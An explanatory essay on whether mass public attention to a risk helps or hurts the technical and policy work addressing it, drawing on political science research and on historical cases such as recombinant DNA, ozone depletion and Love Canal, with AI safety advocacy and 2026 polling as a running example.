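# Does mass public attention to a risk help or hurt the work that addresses it?

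## What the question asks

Public attention to a risk is how much ordinary people, not just specialists, notice it. Researchers measure it by counting news stories or internet searches, or by asking people in surveys whether they have heard of the risk. People who work on serious risks, from climate change to the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control, disagree about whether they should want more public attention. The disagreement matters in practice because a charity with a small budget can hire someone to talk to officials or pay for a film, but usually cannot do both well.

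One prediction is that attention brings resources and political capital. Voters who notice a risk press politicians to act, governments and donors fund research, and able young people choose careers in the field. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the political half of this case for AI. They argue that politicians in democracies respond to public demand. When the public gives an issue little weight, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves, and on AI the technology companies have the stronger lobby. They conclude that anyone who wants regulation must get the public to demand it.

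The opposite prediction is that attention turns a technical problem into a test of group loyalty. Once politicians take sides, people judge a measure by who supports it, and a large part of the country comes to oppose work it had ignored. Policy may also shift toward demands simple enough for a slogan. In his September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warned that a popular movement would get stuck on outdated demands, or that people with related grievances, such as those against large companies, would take it over. He also expected opponents to blame the quieter experts for the protesters' excesses.

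Both predictions could be right, about different risks or about different stages of the same one.

### Attention, concern, salience and pressure

The everyday word "awareness" covers attention, concern, salience and organised pressure, which can rise or fall separately. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is how much weight they give an issue against other issues, for example when they vote. Organised pressure is people acting together, through petitions, lawsuits, donations or campaigns, to make officials or companies do something.

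Public opinion on AI in the autumn of 2026 is an example of high concern with low salience. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series that September, 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, while 30% named the government or poor leadership. Heavy news coverage of AI had not closed this gap in earlier years. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of such coverage, until newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

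Salience is the hardest of these to measure, and the reason lies in its definition. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, started from a standard model of voting, which in its simplest form is:

U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

Here U is how much a voter likes a politician, Sⱼ is what the voter wants on issue j, and Qⱼ is where the politician stands on it. B is negative, so distance lowers liking, and a is a constant. The weights bⱼ are the salience of each issue and add up to 1 for each voter. Pollsters' favourite question, about the "most important problem", picks out the issue on which weight multiplied by dissatisfaction is largest, so it does not measure the weights themselves. Suppose a voter gives climate a weight of 0.6 and the economy 0.4, and current policy is 2 points from what she wants on climate and 5 points from what she wants on the economy. The products are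 1.2 and 2.0, so she names the economy, even though she gives climate more weight. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, got strikingly similar answers both ways and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

The time frame of the question matters too, especially for risks whose worst effects lie ahead. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*) randomly assigned members of a national panel to different wordings. When asked the usual question, about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When others were asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 25% named the environment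 and 10% the economy. A low score on the usual question therefore suggests that people had other things on their minds at that moment, which is what a politician facing an election cares about, but it does not prove that they were indifferent to the risk.

The claim that "voters care about AI" means little unless we know which question the pollster asked. Polls from the American midterm elections of November 2026 gave widely different figures on roughly the same subject. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 44% of registered voters in October rated AI "very important" to their vote. But respondents could give that rating to as many issues as they liked. The percentages for Pew's sixteen issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that data centres,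 which house the computers behind AI, were a major factor for over half of voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, put AI at 1% of what drove people's votes.

Organised pressure can still be strong. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February 2026. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. Lundry, who tracked such votes, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47 local measures across ten states. (Mills cites a count of 40 out of 41.) Lundry reads the results as a protest about household bills, with data centres as the part voters could see. A survey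 that August partly supports this reading. The researchers who ran it reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28% of respondents raised environmental harm, while 13% voiced distrust of AI or its industry. Such pressure may slow AI development without doing much for research on keeping AI under control.

### Technical work and policy work

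Technical work on a risk involves finding out how the danger arises and building things that reduce it, such as cheaper solar panels or tests of whether an AI system follows its instructions when nobody is watching. It needs money, skilled people and freedom to experiment. Publicity plausibly helps with the first two, since legislators like to fund what their voters have heard of and students cannot enter a field they do not know exists. It is less clear that publicity protects the freedom to experiment. Some safety research requires handling the dangerous thing on purpose, as when a virologist grows a virus or an AI researcher trains a model to deceive in order to see whether a test catches it, and an alarmed public may want to forbid such experiments. Money that arrives in a rush can also go to projects that are labelled as work on the risk but do little to reduce it.

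Policy work tries to change laws, treaties, standards or company rules. An issue first has to get on the agenda, meaning that people with the power to decide spend some of their limited time on it. Political scientists have built theories of this step since the 1960s. The policy then needs votes and a design that would reduce the risk, and it has to survive a change of government.

Attention most plausibly helps at the agenda stage. Its effect on votes depends on whether it wins over the undecided faster than it rouses opponents. On policy design, Leicht worries that campaigners could have built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, or around a legal threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train a model. He argues that either demand would have been unworkable by 2025, because the methods for making AI systems more capable had changed.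 A crowd that has marched for an outdated demand will find it harder to drop than a small group of experts would. The reply is that even an excellent design reduces no risk if no legislature takes it up, and that a crude law can be amended later if people still care enough to do so.

Survival is the stage people argue about least, and perhaps they should argue about it more. When one party claims a law as its own victory, the other party has a reason to repeal it. But a law that hardly anyone has heard of has few defenders, so a lobby can get it weakened without political consequences.

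### Party cues and the two strategies

A party cue is a signal from a politician or party about where their side stands, which voters use to form their own views. Voters with no time to read about machine learning can still notice whether a president they trust or dislike supports something. Before the 2026 midterms, Donald Trump spoke strongly for building data centres, and many Democratic candidates campaigned against them. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Party cues could explain that gap, but so could an older difference between the parties over the environment. The slim Republican majority against data centres also shows that Trump's support had not settled the question for his own party.

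Polarisation is a widening gap between party supporters in their views on an issue. A single poll can show how large the gap is on different issues, but not whether it is widening. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 66% of voters who backed Democratic candidates for Congress called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who backed Republicans. For AI, the figures were 54% and 34%.

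People who want to reduce a risk can try to avoid public attention by using an inside strategy, which means persuading officials, experts and companies directly through briefings, research, draft rules and private meetings. An outside strategy means building public pressure through media, protest, petitions and elections. AI safety groups relied mainly on the inside strategy for years and have lately added the outside one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the turn to social video in April as a shift for a movement whose wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits over a decade. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. These figures measure attention but don't show whether viewers became worried or voted differently.

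The two strategies are hard to keep apart. A lobbyist's case is stronger if she can point to a poll or a full public meeting, but a stunt outside a company's office can be held against her at her next briefing, particularly if the same donor funds both the stunt and her lobbying. Leicht thinks officials in the Trump administration were already watching for such links in 2025.

### Compared with what?

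Advocates who ask whether publicity would help usually compare it with continued quiet, which may not be possible. The host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, said in 2026 that AI had become salient in a way it had not been six months earlier, and mentioned AI models "on the loose" and protests against data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion that Mills reported, traced voters' unease to an older distrust of social media companies, which AI executives' own warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced. Safety organisations did not control any of this. If a risk will become public whatever its experts do, they can either decide how to speak early or leave the first account of the problem to a company or a party leader looking for an issue.

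That argument favours speaking, but its premise also supports the other side. If the public is already uneasy, a campaign adds less and may do harm. Leicht's example is the 2025 proposal for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. He argues that public opposition influenced politicians because they believed it was spontaneous, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it if safety groups had organised it beforehand. Trippenbach and colleagues would answer that such diffuse unease ranks too low among voters' priorities to decide much. This is a factual disagreement about how much public concern achieves when nobody organises it.

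Comparing famous risks with obscure ones does not show whether attention helps or hurts, because worse risks attract more attention. Wlezien found, for example, that between 1973 and 2000 Americans named the economy as the top problem more often when economic indicators worsened. Suppose there are 100 severe risks and 100 mild ones, and 80 of the severe risks and 20 of the mild ones become famous. Legislatures pass laws on half of the severe risks and a tenth of the mild ones, regardless of fame. Then 42 of the 100 famous risks have a law (40 severe, 2 mild), compared with 18 of the 100 obscure ones (10 severe, 8 mild). Fame seems to more than double the chance of a law even though it has no effect. The same comparison can also make attention look harmful if severe risks are harder to solve, because the famous ones will then look badly handled.

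What looks like an effect can also be the cause. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%, and the link held after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic traits. They suggest that the issue won votes for Democrats, but people who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, following a party cue. It is no easier to infer cause from trends over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while more people than before said that AI does more harm than good. Learning about AI may have made people more worried, worried people may have read more about it, or events may have caused both changes.

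Case histories have their own bias toward famous risks, because those are the ones people remember. They leave out hazards that a few engineers and a regulator fixed without publicity, as well as obscure hazards that nobody fixed. Experiments, and events that change news coverage by accident, avoid some of these difficulties.

Climate change and AI are the most useful cases for testing the two predictions. Climate change has decades of surveys, research budgets and laws behind it, and several changes of government, so it is possible to see what lasted. It also gives reason not to expect too much from publicity, since the environment stood at 1% on the usual question when Yeager and colleagues asked it in 2009, and at 1% in Gallup's poll of September 2026. But everyone knows how the party politics of climate turned out in the United States, so it is easy to assume that no other outcome was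 possible. For AI, the polling series are short and nobody knows which laws will survive, but Leicht and Trippenbach's group both wrote down their expectations in 2025, before the 2026 midterms and before anyone could know how the dispute would end.

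## What political scientists found about attention and policy, 1960 to 2021

Leicht and Trippenbach's group disagree about AI, but their disagreement rests on much older views of politics. American political scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about who gains when the public starts watching a dispute. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and little of it concerns catastrophes, so it is more useful for explaining how attention can help or hurt than for predicting how large the effect will be for a new risk.

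### Bringing in the crowd

The oldest argument for attention concerns who joins a conflict. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) described a quarrel between Tom and Dick that changes as soon as Harry steps in, whatever Harry does. Whoever is winning in private wants to keep Harry out, and may insist that the matter is private or local, while the loser wants to bring him in. Schattschneider called these efforts the privatisation and socialisation of conflict. He argued that pressure politics begins when people who have lost a private conflict appeal to public authority for relief.

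He built a theory of democracy on this idea in his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*. He argued that the organised groups that lobby government come disproportionately from the well-off, so a dispute that only those groups can see will tend to go their way. Suppose people living beside a chemical plant complain about its fumes, and the owners refuse to act. While the dispute stays between them, the owners win by doing nothing. If the residents get the story into the newspapers, legislators from other districts have to take a position, and the owners' local influence counts for less.

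Schattschneider did not think that widening a conflict always helps the people at risk, since the people it draws in may side against them. He cited opponents of public housing who pushed for local referendums on housing projects to make the policy more visible. He also warned that a larger, irrelevant conflict endangers a cause more than a frontal attack by its opponents, because it takes away the public's attention and loyalty. In a country where the largest conflict is between two parties, that warning comes close to the modern worry about polarisation. He presented these ideas as a point of view, which he said could not be proved.

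Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Few voters follow this subject, and Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. They knew more about the subject than legislators did, lobbied steadily, and sat on the informal committees that did much of the drafting. These advantages matter less when voters care about an issue, as they came to care about executive pay, because politicians then have a reason to learn the subject and defy the managers.

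Trippenbach's group make essentially this argument about technology companies. The argument is strong where a well-organised industry opposes a safety measure and would win without public attention. It is weaker where the industry is indifferent or divided, or wants the rule itself. Culpepper's cases also concern who prevailed, not whether the resulting rules were good.

### Does law follow opinion when people care?

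If attention makes politicians obey the public, law should match public opinion more closely on salient issues than on obscure ones. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research on this question in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had measured its effect, and the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third. The effect was stronger on more salient issues, and it held up when researchers took account of interest groups and elites, which is some evidence against the view that lobbies decide most policy.

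These figures probably overstate how much policy responds to public opinion. Researchers can study the effect of opinion only on issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news. The figures therefore leave out the issues no pollster asked about, which are the ones where Culpepper would expect lobbies to be strongest.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state, in eight areas that included abortion, health care and education, and compared the estimates with state law. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but a state's law agreed with the majority of its residents only about half the time. For example, if a policy tends to pass only when 70% of residents want it, states with high support will have it more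 often, but many states with 55% support will go without it. Issue salience was among the strongest influences on how often law and majority agreed, along with how professional the legislature was and whether its members faced term limits.

Salience brings law closer to what most people want. This is encouraging for people who work on a risk only if most people want something that would reduce it. Lax and Phillips also found that state policy was more polarised than the states' voters, so a legislature that responds strongly to its public may still go further than voters want in the direction of the party in charge.

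### Interest fades, but agencies remain

Anthony Downs, an economist, doubted that the public would watch any problem for long enough to solve it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem soon.
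3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Cars produce smog and traffic jams, for example, but they also let millions of people get around.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some avoid thinking about the subject and some get bored, while a newer problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem stays in a "twilight realm" of low attention with occasional revivals.

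Downs expected only some problems to follow this course: those that hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. A risk whose harm lies in the future is an extreme case of the first condition, since hardly anyone is suffering from it yet.

Downs also claimed that public attention mostly doesn't follow real conditions, which are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. If he was right, that weakens the objection that famous risks are famous because they are severe. But Wlezien found that Americans named the economy as a problem more often when it got worse, which suggests that Downs overstated his claim, at least for problems people experience directly.

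Downs wrote that governments may create institutions and programmes while public interest is high, and that these almost always persist after the public has moved on. Readers who cite him as a pessimist tend to leave out this last stage of his account. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. It was still running programmes when he wrote, some of them successful, but it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

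Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) tested the claim by coding 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came when public concern was highest or just afterwards. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental policy came between 1970 and mid-1982. In five areas with earlier peaks, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations.

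The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. Education, one of the five areas, was busiest in the last period of the researchers' table, so there is no later period to measure. The first "decade" in the data lasts under seven years and the last over twelve, which alone could raise the later counts. An agency can also exist for decades without making anyone safer. The direction of the finding is still believable, because abolishing an agency takes a decision that its staff and the people it serves will resist.

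Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs was vague about timing. If voters learn the cost of a solution before the legislature acts, the surge of interest may produce nothing lasting, but if they learn it afterwards, the new agencies already have budgets. So a short burst of attention can greatly help people who have a bill ready. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones similarly describe American policy in general as long periods of stability and little public attention, interrupted by sudden large changes. One of their examples is the creation in 1965 of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

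### Vivid stories and mistaken rules

A burst of attention can also produce the wrong law. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers a theory of how this happens. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a frightening story raises the risk they perceive, regardless of the statistics. Some of them talk about it, and their listeners take the talk as evidence that the danger is real. Other listeners have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous or ignorant. With each round, people hear more stories and fewer doubts. Politicians and regulators then act on the alarm and direct money to the most vivid danger, even though a less vivid one may be killing more people.

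Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who deliberately set off such cascades. One of their main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. They granted that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a real danger. To guard against harmful ones, they proposed insulating civil servants more from public demands and giving the public easier access to scientific information about risks.

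The theory explains how alarm can grow beyond the evidence, but not how often this happens, and the cases that illustrate it are mostly ones the theorists already regarded as overreactions. Calling something an overreaction also requires knowing roughly how large the risk was. That is possible for a pesticide with decades of health data, but very hard for a catastrophe that has never occurred. The same habit of mind leads people to neglect such a catastrophe, because they cannot recall an example. A campaigner who tells vivid stories about it may be correcting a bias, and judging whether she has overcorrected requires evidence about the risk itself, not a theory of attention.

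### What happens when a president joins in

Kuran and Sunstein feared that everyone would be alarmed together, whereas the political scientist Frances Lee studied how people divide when a president draws attention to an issue. Members of the president's party gain when the president succeeds, while members of the other party gain little and may suffer. Once a president champions a measure, the opposition therefore has a reason to resist it regardless of its content.

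To test this, Lee compared Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008). Presidents spend much of their time on taxes, health care and other subjects that divide the parties anyway, so she controlled for the subject of each vote and analysed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still further apart on items from the president's agenda. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reported her figures for the issues on which the parties had no clear ideological positions. Of these votes, 39% split along party lines without the president's involvement, compared with 56% when the president had taken a position.

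This is some of the best evidence against attention, because it compares more similar cases than a list of famous failures can. It is not conclusive, because within a subject such as science funding, presidents may pick the bills that were already heading for a fight. Party leaders also influence which bills get a recorded vote, so a measure that everybody accepts may never enter the data. And 44% of the votes in the second group did not split on party lines, so a president's support makes a partisan fight more likely but not certain.

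Presidential attention also differs from mass public attention. A president can take a position on a matter that few voters have heard of, and every senator will know about it. A disaster can make a risk front-page news before any party leader has taken it up. Lee's mechanism depends on which party would get the credit, and the size of the audience matters only because it makes the credit worth having. A campaign guided by her findings would worry less about publicity than about a president adopting its cause as a personal project.

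A united majority in Congress can win a party-line vote, but majorities seldom achieve their priorities alone. The University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules Maybe Not* reported that Lee and her colleague James Curry identified 254 policy priorities of majority parties over about thirty years and found only 10, or 4%, on which the majority clearly succeeded without support from the minority party and its top leaders. The 4% is not a success rate for partisan bills, because the other 244 priorities include some that passed with such support as well as those that failed. Still, the finding suggests that a cause that loses the support of either party loses the usual way of making law.

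### Is Congress productive because nobody is watching?

In 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias turned Lee's argument into a general claim about publicity. They argued in the newsletter Slow Boring that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public is not paying attention, and they called this productive but little-noticed side of Congress "Secret Congress". In the last two years of Barack Obama's presidency, after a long deadlock, Congress rewrote federal school policy, authorised $305 billion of infrastructure spending over five years and banned plastic microbeads from beauty products. Under Donald Trump, it tightened money-laundering rules and backed clean-energy research in the Energy Act of 2020. Bills on gun sales and immigration failed over the same years despite enormous coverage.

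The mechanism is the one Lee described, with the addition of voters. A popular and well-known bipartisan bill makes the president look successful, which hurts the other party at the next election. A member who votes for it may also face a challenger in the party's own primary, where voters often prefer someone who fights. Voting for a bill that voters have never heard of does not provoke such a challenge. Bazelon and Yglesias advised advocates to educate congressional staff, find allies in both parties and avoid party labels. They also thought that advocacy groups seek publicity partly because it is easy to show to donors. They made an exception for aggressive campaigning that produces a landslide, after which the winners may not need the other party.

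Their examples are real, but the comparison has a selection problem, since easy bills may attract less coverage. Curry, Lee and Oldham's *On the Congress Beat* examined coverage of the congressional response to COVID-19, chosen as an extreme case of the parties acting together, and found that the news still favoured stories of conflict. If disagreement attracts coverage, bills with little coverage will be less controversial and will pass more often, even if coverage doesn't change anyone's vote. The famous failures listed in Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, on social spending, voting rights and police reform, concern matters that would probably have divided the parties without any publicity.

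Some bills that get little attention are also easy to pass because they do less than they seem to. One of the newsletter's main examples was a bill on drinking water and wastewater, which a reader of Slow Boring said had drawn no coverage because it appropriated no money. In American budgeting, an authorisation permits spending, but Congress must vote separately to provide the funds, and the argument is often over that second vote.

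The list of quiet successes has no matching list of quiet failures. Members introduce thousands of bills in every Congress, and most die in committee without any publicity, so the share of obscure bills that become law is certainly small. A fair test would compare that share with the share for equally divisive bills that became well known. Bazelon and Yglesias did not attempt this comparison.

Some laws have also passed under heavy public attention. The $2.2 trillion relief law of March 2020 did so quickly, although a pandemic is hardly a normal test. The infrastructure law of November 2021 is harder for the theory to explain. When the newsletter appeared, the parties were fighting publicly over that plan, and Bazelon and Yglesias contrasted the fight with quieter progress on water and roads. Within months the plan passed with votes from both parties. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and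 Lee examined the votes on every law from 1973 to 2016, and separately on the landmark laws, and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. If most laws have bipartisan support, a list of obscure bipartisan laws is weak evidence that obscurity helped them pass.

Selection probably does not explain everything, though, because coverage can also change what legislators do. The Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* features the political scientists John Lovett and Mary Layton Atkinson, who have studied how this happens. Lovett found that coverage draws in ordinary members who would otherwise have left a bill to the specialists, and their involvement creates more coverage, until the leadership loses control of the bill. Atkinson found that stories dwell on partisan conflict and procedure at the expense of a bill's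 content, which reduces public support for the change. So a moderate version of "Secret Congress" seems right to me, in which public attention can make a bill harder to pass but does not always do so.

 Publicity probably does lower the chances of a bill that both parties could have accepted, by an amount that these studies leave open.

### Getting considered and getting passed

Attention can push the agenda stage and the vote in opposite directions. In the simplest form:

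chance of a law = chance that legislators consider it × chance that it passes once they do

To use invented numbers, suppose a quiet campaign gives a safety bill a 5% chance of serious consideration, and a bill considered without publicity passes 60% of the time. The chance of a law is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%. A loud campaign raises the chance of consideration to 50%, but it also rouses opponents, who cut the chance of passage after consideration to 10%. The chance of a law is then 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%. Attention makes a bill under consideration six times less likely to pass, but it still helps overall because it makes consideration ten times more likely. It would hurt overall if the chance of passage after consideration fell below 6%, since 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.03.

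The content of the law matters too. If the loud campaign produces a cruder law that reduces the risk only half as much as the quiet campaign's law would, its expected value is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, against 0.03 for the quiet campaign. With these numbers, the loud campaign is better only if its law reduces the risk more than 60% as much as the quiet one.

Changing the starting point changes the answer much more than small adjustments do:

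| Invented situation | Quiet campaign | Loud campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Few legislators know of the risk | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| The bill is already on the agenda | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Few know of the risk, and an industry can block the bill in private | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

In the second row, publicity only brings opponents. Bazelon and Yglesias described this situation when they wrote about bills with supporters in both parties. The third row is the situation Culpepper described, where a quiet campaign is nearly hopeless because the other side is better at working quietly. Schattschneider's advice to the losing side also applies there. Kuran and Sunstein's objection concerns how useful the law is, and Downs's concerns how long the 50% lasts before the public loses interest.

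Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from scholars studying different stages of lawmaking and different opponents. Public attention weakens an industry lobby but gives a rival party more to gain from blocking a bill. The theories conflict directly when a campaign faces both opponents. An industry that is losing the public argument can look for a party to defend it, and an opposition party may welcome the money and the issue. Publicity then reduces the lobby's influence in private but gives it a partisan ally, and the campaign has to judge which would be harder to beat.

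## Gene splicing, ozone, toxic waste, nuclear war and AIDS, 1973 to 1996

Political scientists have mostly studied laws and votes, so their work offers little evidence about how public attention affects research. Five public alarms in the United States between 1973 and 1996 provide some. All five became famous, so they can't show how often attention helps. But in most of them, some demands succeeded and others failed under the same public pressure, which makes it easier to see what else affected the outcome.

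### Gene splicing

Molecular biologists were the first to raise the alarm about their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join genes from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared that an ordinary gut bacterium carrying a foreign gene might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 a group under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. Everyone complied, as Berg and Singer recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The next day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules.

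The wider public became involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. After a local newspaper ran a cover story in June 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought the university over parking and building, called hearings. According to a contemporary account in Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause. The pause covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, and the council later extended it by three months. Meanwhile, a review board of seven residents heard both sides. None of them had done biological research. Cambridge Day mentions a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's, and the council agreed in early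 1977.

The controversy slowed some research. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of it. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the Asilomar restrictions were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978. The delay probably added little safety, since Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health after twenty years.

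In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the local rules nevertheless helped the biotechnology industry. Cambridge extended them to private companies in 1981, and ninety communities in the Boston area had similar rules by 2024. Banks lending for laboratories and factories wanted to know that a town would not forbid the work later. When Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, the company Biogen asked the city to restore them, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). But companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which gave them reason to settle there under almost any law. And a company that prefers known rules to a possible ban might have preferred that nobody propose a ban at all. Other historians, such as Susan Wright, put more weight on national politics, where Congress passed no law and scientists kept control of oversight.

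### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports that Americans responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The household products company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, and in 1978 the federal government banned them in most sprays. The alarm also led Congress to order NASA, the space agency, to study the upper atmosphere, and that research continued after the alarm had faded.

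Public interest then faded, while industry kept using CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam and to clean electronics. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFC use roughly in half by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

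Accounts differ on how much credit the public deserves for the treaty. The boycott of spray cans came a decade earlier, so it cannot explain the timing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that even the hole over Antarctica did not drive the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. Another explanation is financial. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and Maxwell and Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from selling more expensive substitutes once the law took the cheaper CFCs off the market. The US government's analysis put the treaty's benefits to the country at more than a hundred times the costs.

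The 1978 ban suggests how the two explanations fit together. Pump sprays and other propellants were already available and cheap, so public pressure was enough to remove CFCs from spray cans. CFCs stayed in refrigerators, which had no such replacement. The ban also showed producers that a government could outlaw their product, which gave DuPont a reason to prepare for further restrictions. Public pressure may therefore have contributed to the treaty even though it was not strong in 1987. That is difficult to prove, because nobody can observe what DuPont would have done if Americans had ignored the 1974 warning.

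### Toxic waste

Love Canal is Kuran and Sunstein's example of an availability cascade. Residents learned in the late 1970s that chemicals from an old dump were seeping into their homes, and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in August 1978. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that a pilot study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study lacked a proper control group. Angry residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours, and two days later Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. Here public pressure made the government act on research that could not support a conclusion.

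That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up dumps, mostly from taxes on oil and chemical companies. Congress added $8.5 billion in 1986. The following year the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, which raised serious questions about whether this was the best use of the money. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts had ranked 31 environmental problems by the harm each was still causing. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, who took part, compared their rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986.

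The public ranked chemical waste disposal first of fifteen problems, while the experts rated hazardous waste sites a medium to low risk. The public ranked indoor air pollution tenth, but the experts considered it a high risk to health. Global warming ranked last with the public, although the experts expected it to do great damage to nature and property. Allen wrote that the EPA's priorities and legal powers matched public opinion more closely than they matched the experts' estimates. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later cited the EPA's scientific advisers, who had reached a similar judgement about the agency's spending.

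In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. People seem to have understood that the danger was local and objected anyway, rather than simply being confused. Allen suggested that they minded a risk more when somebody had imposed it on them and there was a culprit to blame. The experts had deliberately left these considerations out.

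The rankings also measured the risk that remained under existing controls. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, noted that a problem's risk may be low because the EPA is paying attention to it. A low ranking therefore did not show that the controls were unnecessary. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), compared births near Superfund sites with births slightly further away, before and after the clean-up, and estimated that cleaning a site reduced birth defects nearby by 20 to 25%.

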